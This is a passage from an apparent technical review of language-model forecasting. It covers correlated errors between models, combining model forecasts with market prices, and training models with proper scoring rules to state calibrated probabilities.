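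Paleka and colleagues found that many questions in one benchmark depended on the 2024 American presidential election. They warn that this can reward gambling, because a forecaster who bets everything on one result has a good chance of coming first. In the example above, a forecaster who acts as if the first candidate is certain to win gives every event 84.5%. That forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.231, worse than the 0.210 for the honest 70%, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models gamble this way, and they recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods.

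Weighting can also reduce the influence of questions with correlated outcomes. In its spring 2026 tournament for forecasting bots, Metaculus gave some questions less weight because their outcomes might be correlated. Without the weights, the same ten bots would have led, with only eighth and tenth place switched, so correlated outcomes did not decide the ranking.

### How correlated are different models' errors?

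The best-known measurement of correlated errors comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. All three models are far behind the best models of late 2026. They had no search, and the prompt asked for a probability with no explanation. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome and calculated its correlation for each pair of models.

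The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.77. Some of the outcomes may have been in the training data, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly and with extreme confidence. This gave a mean of 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise. For comparison, he cites an earlier study for correlations of 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters.

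These correlations don't measure shared mistakes alone, because subtracting the outcome o from a forecast p gives

p − o = (p − π) + (π − o)

The forecaster is responsible only for p − π. The gap π − o between the best available probability and the outcome is the same for everyone who forecasts the question, however good they are. If two forecasters have independent noise with variance s², and v is the average of π(1 − π) over the questions, the correlation between their measured errors is

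v / (v + s²)

For events with a 50% chance, v is 0.25. If two forecasters are typically ten points off, independently of each other, s² is 0.01 and their measured errors correlate at 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96. The correlation rises to 0.99 if they are typically five points off, and to 1 if both are perfect. A correlation of 0.77 therefore does not by itself show that the models share mistakes.

In tests by Alur and colleagues, averaging ten runs of the AIA Forecaster lowered its Brier score by only about 4%. By that measure, the ten runs were equivalent to only about 1.04 independent forecasts. But this figure may be too low, because much of the Brier score may reflect uncertainty about the events that no forecaster could have removed.

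Spiro's other figures allow a rough correction. With each model's average bias removed, the models' errors have a variance of about 0.16, and the covariance between two models' errors is about 0.125. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. If the crowd's forecasts were the best available, the shared gap π − o would account for 0.084 of both the variance and the covariance. That leaves a variance of about 0.08 and a covariance of about 0.04, so the models' departures from the crowd would correlate at about 0.5. By this estimate, the models did share errors, and the three were worth about 1.5 independent forecasters.

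The estimate is crude because the crowd's forecasts were imperfect and the models may have known some of the outcomes. The crowd could also read the news while the models had no search, so part of the correlation may reflect news that all three models lacked. A better measure would subtract the crowd's forecast from each model's forecast, question by question, and correlate the differences.

Spiro estimates that the three models amount to about 1.3 independent forecasts. The standard formula gives 1.18 for three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77, and approaches 1.3 only as the number of forecasts grows without limit.

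The comparison with humans isn't like for like either, because Spiro did not measure correlations between people on these questions. By his measure, two unbiased people with independent noise would have a correlation of at least 0.5 on yes-or-no questions, because a probability that averages π can't have a variance above π(1 − π), so s² can't exceed v. Correlations of 0.1–0.3 would require a different kind of question or error, or people who were badly biased or tended to err in opposite directions.

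Spiro also found that the models' average errors in five topic areas resembled those of the Metaculus crowd before ChatGPT's release, with a correlation of 0.87. He suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data. In technology, both the models and the crowd overestimated the chance of events by about 25 percentage points. But this comparison has the same flaw, because both averages use largely the same outcomes. Only 16 technology questions predate ChatGPT's release, so if unusually few of those events happened by chance, people and models would both look too optimistic. With only five topics, the correlation also falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

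Comparing forecasts with each other doesn't require outcomes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts from newer models with search on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two forecasts are equal and grows as they move apart. GPT-5's and Kimi K2.5's forecasts were close to Gemini 3 Pro's. Those of Grok 4 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that the team had trained for forecasting differed more.

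The team then scored every way of dividing five forecasts among the five models, with at most three from any one model. On their scale, a forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best group had two forecasts from the trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Excluding Grok lowered the best possible score by about 1.7 points, although Grok ranked only third by itself. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because the remaining models could replace either one.

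These differences are small for a sample of 113 questions, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the best group on the same questions they used to score it. They give no margins of error and regard only the order of the contributions as robust. Divergence alone doesn't show that a model adds information, because a model that gave random numbers would also diverge from the others. Grok was useful because it disagreed with the other models while being about as accurate.

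### Evidence from questions with fixed answers

Estimation questions make shared mistakes easier to measure because the quantity is fixed and luck doesn't affect the answer. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The models were small or medium-sized and did not use extended reasoning, so the results may not hold for the best current systems. The results also concern question answering rather than predictions of future events.

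The study measures each error in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of 2. It splits the error of answer k to question j into three parts:

error = μ + cⱼ + uⱼₖ

Here μ is the model's overall bias, cⱼ is the additional error that all its answers to question j share, and uⱼₖ is the variation between answers. For the typical model, cⱼ made up 90.6% of the variance. At that correlation, 30 answers provide only as much information as 1.10 independent ones.

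Answers to the same question varied independently around the model's average for that question, but the average itself was usually wrong. Combining 30 answers therefore reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. In a test of four models, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 increased the spread between answers more than fourfold but changed the error of a ten-answer average by about 1% at most.

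Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 of them would provide about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this pattern explained only about 17% of the variance in cⱼ. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause either. The models seem to share more specific errors, perhaps because they learned from similar texts or because some questions are misleading, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

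Fortuna and Bertalanič also tested recalibration by fitting a straight line from a model's average estimate to the true answer, both on a logarithmic scale. They fitted the line on nine tenths of the questions and applied it to the rest. Combining 30 answers reduced the error by 4.3% with recalibration and 1.5% without it, compared with a single uncorrected answer. The improvement came from removing the overall bias μ. The variance of cⱼ changed by only 0.5%, because the line corrects an estimate of one million in the same way whether the true answer is one million or one billion.

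Letting copies of a model discuss their answers made them agree more but did not make them much more accurate. In teams of five, each copy saw the others' answers and could revise its own. After two rounds, the spread within teams had fallen by 93%, but the variance of cⱼ had hardly changed, so agreement after such a discussion is poor evidence of accuracy.

Different models can also choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option legal questions and reports that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. How far this exceeds chance depends on how agreement was counted. If the figure is the share of wrong models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model got wrong counts as 100%.

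A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but 15 models guessing independently would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The 98.4% is therefore no evidence that the group as a whole knows the answers, although Manrique and colleagues interpret it that way.

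### When larger groups stop helping

Conventional forecasting models have the same problem. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, examined forecasts that research groups submitted to the US CDC during the COVID-19 pandemic. Among the models that forecast weekly cases, errors had an average correlation of about 0.60. Many of the models used similar methods and the same data on cases, hospital admissions and deaths. As with Spiro's figure, part of this correlation comes from events that no model could have predicted, such as a sudden surge that makes every forecast too low.

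From April 2020 to November 2021, the CDC's combined forecast had 66% of the error of a baseline that repeats the latest observation. The best single model had 67%, so combining 28 models improved on it by only about 1%. However, the median model had 87%, and nobody could have known beforehand which would be best.

Dudley and Eisenberg calculate that 28 independent, unbiased models, each with 95% of the baseline's error, would together have about 3% of it. This is too optimistic because averaging divides the variance by 28, but the typical error only by √28, which gives about 18%. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging multiplies the typical error by √(0.6 + 0.4/28), or 0.78, which would lower the median model's 87% to 68%. The combined forecast's figure is close, at 66%, but the match is partly luck because the correlation and the 66% come from different sets of forecasts.

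*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament about new business ventures in which the average of all 20 language models was less accurate than the best model alone. Combining two strong models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, gave a slight improvement that could be due to chance.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a Metaculus tournament with far more entrants. A team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against a team of ten professional forecasters, a difference that could easily be chance. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. If the professionals gave that outcome 70%, a score of −12 would mean the bots gave it about 62%.

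In the spring tournament, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, then levelled off at around 50 bots. Metaculus attributes the decline to the lower skill of the added bots.

Correlated errors and the extra bots' lower skill can together explain this decline, but neither can alone. If all the bots are equally good, the variance of their average error, s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), never rises as n grows, so extra bots might not help but wouldn't make the average worse. Now suppose the ten best bots are typically off by 10 points and the other 264 by 20 points, with no bias. If their errors are independent, an average of the ten would be off by about 3 points and an average of all 274 by about 1. If the errors of all the bots instead have a correlation of 0.6, the average of the ten would be off by about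 8 points and the average of all 274 by about 15.

The calculation uses averages, while Metaculus takes the median on yes-or-no questions, but the reasoning is similar. The weaker bots probably made larger errors, and in the same direction. In the spring, 65 of the 173 bots were Metaculus's own, mostly using different models but all with the same prompt, which may have made their errors more alike. The shared error could be a general tendency, such as staying too close to 50%, or separate mistakes on particular questions. Fitting a recalibration map to the large team's median on earlier questions would help tell which, because the map could correct a general tendency but would leave most of the separate mistakes.

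## What can reduce the errors that recalibration leaves?

Averaging and recalibration combine or adjust forecasts the analyst already has, so neither can identify the questions on which those forecasts all share a mistake. That takes new information from a source that is wrong on different questions, such as a prediction market, a crowd of human forecasters, a statistical model, another language model or a document that the model didn't find in earlier runs. The source doesn't have to be more accurate than the existing forecasts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger one whose forecasts duplicate the others.

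### When a less accurate forecast helps

Suppose a prediction market gives an event the probability g and a language model gives it f. An analyst can move the market's forecast part of the way towards the model's:

h = g + λ(f − g)

With λ = 0.2, a market forecast of 70% and a model forecast of 55% combine to 67%. *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, by Aditi Tiwari, Aashrith Bandaru and Heng Ji (2026), works out when this improves the Brier score. Let d = f − g be the disagreement and e = g − o the market's error, where o is the outcome. The combined forecast has an error of e + λd, so its Brier score is

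average of e² + 2λ × (average of de) + λ² × (average of d²)

The first term is the market's own score, and the last can only make the score worse. A positive λ can therefore help only if the average of de is negative, which means that the model tends to be below the market when the market is too high and above it when the market is too low. The best λ and the improvement it brings are

λ = −(average of de) / (average of d²)

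improvement = (average of de)² / (average of d²)

Setting λ to 1 gives the model's own Brier score, which leads to a simpler form of the condition. The average of de is negative exactly when

model's Brier score − market's Brier score < average of d²

A model that is less accurate than the market should still get some weight, as long as its Brier score is worse by less than the mean squared difference between their forecasts. If the two are equally accurate but don't always agree, the best weight λ is 1/2.

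In the next example, the outcome depends on two clues. The market's price reflects only the stronger clue, and the model's forecast reflects only the weaker one. The clues combine to give four kinds of question, which are equally common.

| Market | Model | Events that happen | Mix with λ = 0.1 | Mix after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 90% | 78% | 90% |
| 80% | 40% | 70% | 76% | 70% |
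| 20% | 60% | 30% | 24% | 30% |
| 20% | 40% | 10% | 22% | 10% |
| **Brier score: 0.160** | **0.240** | | **0.159** | **0.150** |

Both forecasters are calibrated, so recalibrating either one alone would not improve it. The model is barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, and its Brier score is 0.08 worse than the market's. It should still get some weight, because that gap is smaller than the mean squared disagreement of 0.10. The average of de is −0.01, so the best λ is 0.1. Mixing alone improves the score by only 0.001. However, the mix has four different values where the market had two, and they are in the same order as the true frequencies, so a recalibration map can now give each kind of question its true frequency.

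### How the competence gate works

Tiwari and colleagues apply this idea in a method they call a competence gate, which combines one outside forecast with forecasts from four language models. The outside forecast comes from a prediction market, a forecasting crowd or, for questions about economic and other data series, a set of statistical models. The language models make their forecasts without seeing the outside one.

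The gate starts with a single set of weights, one for each of the five forecasts. These weights minimise the squared error on all the questions resolved so far, with a small penalty on large weights. They must sum to 1 but can be negative, and about 21% were. A negative weight moves the combination away from a model's forecast, which can help if that forecast has a larger version of an error that the others also have.

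It then fits separate weights for each of the nine question sources. As with the study's Platt maps, the weights for a source with n resolved questions move only n/(n + 50) of the way from the shared weights to those fitted on that source alone.

The last step recalibrates the combined forecast with isotonic regression, fitted to the gate's earlier forecasts with known outcomes. Each earlier forecast keeps the weights available at the time, because the current weights already reflect its outcome.

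### What the gate adds to an outside forecast

The main test covered 4,974 resolved questions. The outside forecast in the comparison was recalibrated with Platt scaling, so the gate gets no credit for fixing errors that an analyst could have fixed without language models.

| Forecast | Brier score | Against the calibrated outside forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated outside forecast | 0.07573 | |
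| Best single language model | 0.09461 | 24.94% worse |
| Weighted combination of the language models | 0.08731 | 15.30% worse |
| Outside forecast and models, one set of weights | 0.07428 | 1.91% better |
| Competence gate | 0.07319 | 3.35% better |

The 95% interval for the gate's improvement runs from 1.80% to 4.90%. The improvement is still about 3.1% against an outside forecast recalibrated with isotonic regression, so it does not come merely from a more flexible recalibration map. Four methods that combine the forecasts in more complex ways scored slightly better than the gate, but the differences could be due to chance.

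The gain depended on the outside forecast. It was about 7% on questions from the forecasting site INFER and 5% on those from the market Manifold, but only 0.6% on Polymarket, where the interval included zero. Forecasts of share prices hardly improved either. Both the outside forecast and the gate scored about 0.242 on these questions, close to the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would score.

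Models contributed most where few people had traded or forecast. In the quarter of market and crowd questions with the lowest participation, the four models had an average combined weight of 0.20, compared with 0.03 in the quarter with the highest. If the market says 70% and all the models say 55%, a weight of 0.20 moves the forecast by three points, while a weight of 0.03 moves it by less than half a point. Busy markets may already reflect most of what the models could add, but participation was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the questions could also explain the pattern.

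A later test on 1,173 questions, with forecast dates from 26 February 2026 onwards, was inconclusive. The Brier score improved by 0.0023, almost as much as the 0.0025 in the main test, but the 95% interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049. The team estimates that confirming a gain of this size would take about 1,800 unrelated events, and the test had 947.

### Track record against self-declared confidence

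The same study compared two ways of predicting when a language model will beat the outside forecast. One was the model's self-declared confidence, and the other was an estimate fitted to data on which of the two had the smaller squared error on earlier questions. Confidence was no better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.463 and 0.501 for the four models. The fitted estimate had an AUROC of 0.681.

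The comparison favors past performance in some ways. Its AUROC covers all four models together, so it benefits from identifying the better models, while each confidence figure covers only one. The estimate based on past performance also uses the question's source and other signals available at the time of the forecast. When Tiwari and colleagues fitted the confidence figures to past outcomes too, allowing for the source, the AUROCs for confidence rose to between 0.533 and 0.572. Past performance still had a higher AUROC in this fairer comparison.

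Each model was also shown both forecasts and asked for the probability that its own would have the smaller error. These probabilities had an AUROC of 0.594, hardly better than the 0.589 from measuring how far apart the two forecasts were.

The team separately tested how well each signal predicts when a combination will help, which is different from predicting when a model will win. They ranked questions by each signal, kept the top part of the ranking and averaged the gate's improvement over every possible cut-off. The average improvement was 0.0025 with a random ranking, 0.0029 with confidence fitted to past outcomes and 0.0050 with past performance.

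These comparisons were a secondary test, and the gate doesn't use their results. The four models were open models from 2024 and 2025, well behind the best of late 2026, and they had no search. They also forecast retrospectively. The team required at least 31 days between a model's training cutoff and the forecast date, which reduces the risk that the model already knew the outcome but doesn't rule it out. A newer model with search might beat outside forecasts more often, and its stated confidence might be a better indicator of when it will.

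### Combining forecasts with market prices

Alur and colleagues combined forecasts from the AIA Forecaster, a stronger system with search, with prices from heavily traded prediction markets on 322 questions, each with five forecast dates. They fitted two nonnegative weights that summed to 1, and tested each combined forecast using weights fitted to the others.

| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Market price | Combination | Weight on the AIA Forecaster |
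|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily traded markets (1,610 forecasts) | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| ForecastBench market questions (76) | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 |

On the heavily traded markets, the AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the price, but combining its forecasts with the price improved on the price alone by about 4%. Given a weight of 0.33 and a gap of 0.015 between the two Brier scores, the formula for the best λ implies that the forecasts typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points. It also gives a Brier score of 0.106 for the combination, which matches the actual score. The weight is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47.

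On the ForecastBench questions, combining the market price with the AIA Forecaster did slightly worse than using the AIA Forecaster alone. This probably isn't a fair test of whether the price holds extra information, because the forecast may already have included the price. The score of 0.075 matches the version of the system that had the market price in its prompt, while the version without it scored 0.085. The test also had only 76 questions, and the interval for the price's weight ran from 0 to 0.58.

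An analyst who will use a model's forecast alone should show the model the price, but one who plans to combine the forecast with the price should get the forecast before showing it. When Tiwari and colleagues showed their models the outside forecast, the models' own Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098. But their average disagreement with the outside forecast fell from 12.6 to 7.2 points, and the gain available from combining the two forecasts fell from 0.0015 to 0.0007.

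The search agent BLF takes the first approach by putting the crowd's forecast in the prompt. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that this substantially improved its forecasts on market questions. BLF scored 2.3 points higher on the Brier Index than the market price alone, but with only 200 such questions the difference could be due to chance. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets about which words or topics people will mention, and found that telling a model to evaluate the price as a baseline improved its calibration. Mixing the price with the model's forecast then improved predictions further.

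A market forecasts more accurately than a large group of models without current information. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared language models with prices on Manifold, using the price on the date each model's training data ended so that neither had later news. On 208 questions, the models' Brier scores were 1.61 to 2.64 times the market's. Averaging all the models still gave about twice the market's score. By the condition above, a forecaster with twice the market's Brier score should get a positive weight only if the mean squared disagreement between their forecasts is larger than the market's score.

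### Mixing different language models

When no market or crowd exists, other language models are the easiest source of forecasts with different errors. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested whether two weaker models can replace a stronger one. They arranged 70 models from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions, and set aside the most accurate model in each group. They then combined every pair of the remaining models (1,121 pairs), fitting two weights on half the questions and scoring the combined forecasts on the other half.

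In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the best single model, and in every group at least one pair came within 5% of that model's Brier score. But the team picked the best pair using scores on the test questions, which wouldn't be available in advance, and most groups had dozens of pairs. Among all pairs, 28% matched or beat the best model, compared with 6% when the two forecasts were averaged. A more dependable result is that 96% of the fitted pairs did better than both of their members.

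Part of this gain is recalibration, because the two weights didn't have to sum to 1. In one group, the best pair gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large a weight of 0.23. If both models forecast 60%, the combined forecast is 41%. In all five groups where Peng and colleagues see the clearest gains, the best pair's weights sum to between 0.66 and 0.79. Such weights lower every forecast by a fifth to a third, which suits models whose probabilities are generally too high.

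In the group with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, 27 of the 28 pairs matched the best single model when the team added weighted probabilities. Only two did when the team added weighted log-odds, which can move forecasts towards or away from 50% but can't lower all of them.

To check this, the team applied Platt scaling to each weaker model separately. The best recalibrated model did as well as the best pair in only two of the 16 groups, so recalibration probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But the check isn't decisive, because there were many more pairs than models, so a pair was more likely to score well by luck. Recalibrating the strongest model would also have made a fairer benchmark.

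Adding more models helped little. The number of groups in which some combination matched the best model was 11 with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five. The kind of model added seems to matter more than the number of models. Aitchison and colleagues found that mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts are similar, gained at most 0.6 points on their 100-point scale over the better of the two. Moving weight to the model they had trained for forecasting gained about 2.7 points. In both cases, the best mix was chosen on the test questions.

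A weaker source can also make a combined forecast worse if its weight doesn't reflect its record. In the venture tournament of *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, combining the best human evaluator with Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a correlation of 0.67 with the actual results, lower than Gemini's alone. The tournament used averaging and voting rules that don't learn weights from outcomes. Weights fitted to earlier results could have given the human less influence, but only if there had been enough of those results.

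### Giving each run different evidence

Runs of a single model can also make different errors if they read different documents. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) built InfoDelphi on this principle in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*. The system gives every agent the most relevant half of the documents and divides the rest among them, so each agent has some that no other agent has seen. The agents then exchange arguments and the documents behind them, but not their probabilities, because sharing those might pull the group towards a common number. After the last round of discussion, the system averages their forecasts and moves the average towards 30%.

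InfoDelphi's Brier score was 13% better than that of the strongest alternative on 250 Polymarket questions and 18% better on 231 questions from another benchmark, FutureX. The FutureX result is a better test because the team set the final adjustment using the Polymarket questions and left it unchanged for FutureX. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when all the agents read the same documents, but results were similar whether the agents shared 30%, 50% or 70% of them. This fits an experiment described in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, in which discussion improved the accuracy of groups of different models but not of groups of copies of one model.

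### Searching to settle disagreements

Independent runs often disagree because only some of them take a decisive fact into account. BLF made five forecasts of whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. Four runs gave weight to the American government's order to rename the Gulf of Mexico. The fifth lowered its forecast from 65% to 28% because the site used fixed map images, which someone would have to redraw. The average forecast was 57%, and the site did not make the change in time. Averaging gave the fifth run only a fifth of the weight, while a further search might have confirmed that it was right.

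The supervisor in the AIA Forecaster runs such searches, then produces a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high. Otherwise, it keeps the average of the ten runs.

On 498 ForecastBench questions, the supervisor lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 for the simple average to 0.1125. This difference is about a third of the gain from averaging, and Alur and colleagues give no margin of error for it. Supervisors that didn't search did worse than the simple average, so the benefit probably comes from the additional evidence rather than from reviewing the same arguments again.

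BLF's developer got the opposite result with a similar supervisor. It could also search to resolve disagreements, but it did worse than the simple average on ForecastBench questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* calls this finding preliminary and gives no figures. Differences in design could matter here, since BLF's version received the runs' reasoning without their probabilities, and the description mentions no rule for falling back on the average when the supervisor is unsure.

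That rule makes the AIA Forecaster depend on self-declared confidence at one point, since the supervisor's own rating decides whether its forecast replaces the average. An analyst can test whether the rating is a good basis for that decision by recording both the average and the supervisor's forecast for every question, including those where the supervisor reports low confidence, and comparing their Brier scores at each confidence level once the questions resolve. If the supervisor's forecasts aren't better than the average when its confidence is high, the system should keep the average or combine the two forecasts using weights fitted to their records.

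## Can a model be trained on outcomes to state calibrated probabilities?

Training on outcomes can make a model's stated probabilities much better calibrated, at least on questions like those in the training set. It can also improve discrimination, which a single increasing recalibration map can't do. But it takes far more compute than fitting a map, and the benefit doesn't always carry over to new kinds of question.

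The usual method is reinforcement learning on resolved questions. The model gets a question and information from before a chosen forecast date, then writes several forecasts, often eight, each with its own reasoning. A program scores each forecast against the outcome, so nobody has to grade the reasoning. It uses a proper scoring rule, under which honest probabilities get the best expected score. It then subtracts the group's average score from each score and adjusts the model's weights to make text that led to above-average scores more likely.

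### Why the choice of reward matters

The table shows what a model can expect if it states various probabilities for an event with a 70% chance.

| Stated probability | Brier score (lower is better) | Probability given to the actual outcome | Chance of being on the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.54 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.58 | 70% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.62 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.66 | 70% |
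| 100% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 70% |

Under the Brier score, the best forecast is 70%. If the reward is instead the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, the best forecast is 100%. A reward for being on the right side of 50% is the same for every forecast in the table, so it doesn't discourage certainty.

A model has to train on many similar questions to learn that 70% is the right forecast, because on any single event that happened, 100% would have scored better. The Brier score pushes a forecast p towards the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, with a strength of 2|o − p|. Suppose a model states 90% for 100 events, of which 70 happen. Those 70 each push the forecast up with a strength of 0.2, or 14 in total, while the other 30 each push it down with a strength of 1.8, or 54 in total, so training lowers the forecast. At 70%, both totals are 42 and the forecast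 stops moving.

### Early results and a source of overconfidence

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, giving it news headlines from before each forecast date. They later added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes made it memorize the outcomes. They tested the model on 1,265 questions with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved.

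| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

GRPO compares each forecast with its group's average, and ReMax compares it with a different baseline. Both trained models were better calibrated than o1, a much larger model that was among the best at the time but is far behind the best models of late 2026. Only the seven-run combination was significantly more accurate than o1. Some of its advantage may come from combining runs, since a ReMax model trained on the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199. The market price was far more accurate than any of the models.

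The standard version of GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Turtel and colleagues found that this made forecasts extreme. Without other safeguards, the model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and it gave exactly 0% to some events that were merely unlikely. When they removed the division, the share of forecasts in those ranges fell to 7.9%. But the model then sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so they added penalties for such text.

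In the example of the 100 events, the division causes overconfidence. When a group's forecasts are close together, the spread of their scores is proportional to the strength of the push. Dividing by that spread makes every push equally strong, so the 70 upward pushes outweigh the 30 downward ones whether the forecast is 70%, 90% or 99%, and training drives it towards 100%. The Brier score is still proper, but the updates no longer optimize it.

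*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes, where the division can make forecasts too extreme, too flat or tilted towards particular outcomes. In the paper's experiments, the division worsened the probability scores but hardly changed how often the model's top-ranked outcome came true, so a team monitoring only accuracy would have missed the damage.

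### Training a model to search

A forecaster can lose accuracy by missing evidence, which Ye and colleagues call the information gap, or by misjudging the evidence it has, which they call the reporting gap. Suppose the articles an agent has read justify a forecast of 70%, while the full archive would justify 90% in half of such cases and 50% in the other half. The missing evidence adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the expected Brier score. If the agent then states 80% instead of 70%, the misjudgement adds another 0.1², or 0.01. A recalibration map can remove only the second increase.

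To reduce both, the team let the model search a dated news archive during training. The model forecast each of 1,028 Polymarket events, usually on several dates, and received a separate reward for each forecast. On 230 later events, the share of correct top choices rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and the Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores are high because the multi-option Brier score adds up the squared errors for every option. Assigning equal probabilities to all options would have scored 0.771. The team swapped evidence between models and found that both searching and reporting had improved.

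Developers can also train a model on questions that are still open when it forecasts them, so it cannot have memorised the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) did this with a Brier reward for eight consecutive days, then tested each day's version of the model on the same 500 questions and found that the forecasts had improved. This training has to wait for events to resolve, so it favours questions with short horizons.

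### Five scoring rules with the same ideal answer

Stating the true probability earns the best expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule, but training with different rules doesn't necessarily produce the same forecaster. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B with five different rules, keeping the 7,076 training questions, the number of training steps and all other settings the same. The questions came from news events, and the prompts included summaries of earlier articles. Each trained model was then tested on 965 other questions, forecasting each one five times.

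The strength of the push under any of these rules has the form

w(p) × (o − p)

where the weight w(p) depends on the rule. If an event's true probability is π, the average push is w(p) × (π − p). This is zero at p = π for every rule, which is why they share an ideal answer. Away from that point, the weight determines how strongly training corrects the forecast. The Brier score has a constant weight of 2, while the log score has a weight of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is largest near 0% and 100%. The second column of the table compares each rule's weight at a forecast of 5% with its weight at 50%.

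| Training reward | Weight at 5% relative to 50% | Brier score | Log loss | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 5.3 | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 1 | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.4 | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 8.9 | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00001 | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | – | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

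The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and AUROC, and the log-trained model had the best log loss and ECE. Beta(8,8), a rule that puts almost all its weight near 50%, gave the worst calibration of the five. It barely distinguishes a forecast of 5% from one of 1%, and many forecasts should be low because only 28.5% of the test events happened. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, even a weak training signal would eventually bring every forecast to the right value. In practice, training stopped after 200 steps, and a change that improves one forecast can worsen another, so the rule's weights influence which errors remain.

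The differences between the best rules are small, and the main comparison trained only one model per rule. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training three times each. Both sets of models had an average AUROC of 0.7395, and the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662). The log-trained models also still had a better average ECE (0.043 against 0.066), although the worst of the three, at 0.063, was only slightly better than the Brier-trained average.

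The models differed more consistently in the kind of error they made. The team used a statistical model to split errors into bias, missing information and noise, which is random variation unrelated to the outcome. In the repeated runs, the Brier-trained models' forecasts contained more information about outcomes, while the log-trained models' forecasts had less bias and noise. A Brier-trained model may therefore benefit more from combining several forecasts. In the main comparison, taking the median of five forecasts improved its score by 0.0038, compared with 0.0026 for the log-trained model. The team used the same settings for every rule, so the ranking might change under other settings.

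### Is a trained probability still self-declared confidence?

A trained model still writes its own probability, so a user who trusts the number only because the model wrote it is relying on the model's own stated confidence. Training connects the number to outcomes but doesn't guarantee calibration. EF-8B, a small forecasting model, was trained on resolved questions, yet its forecasts above 50% were still much too high.

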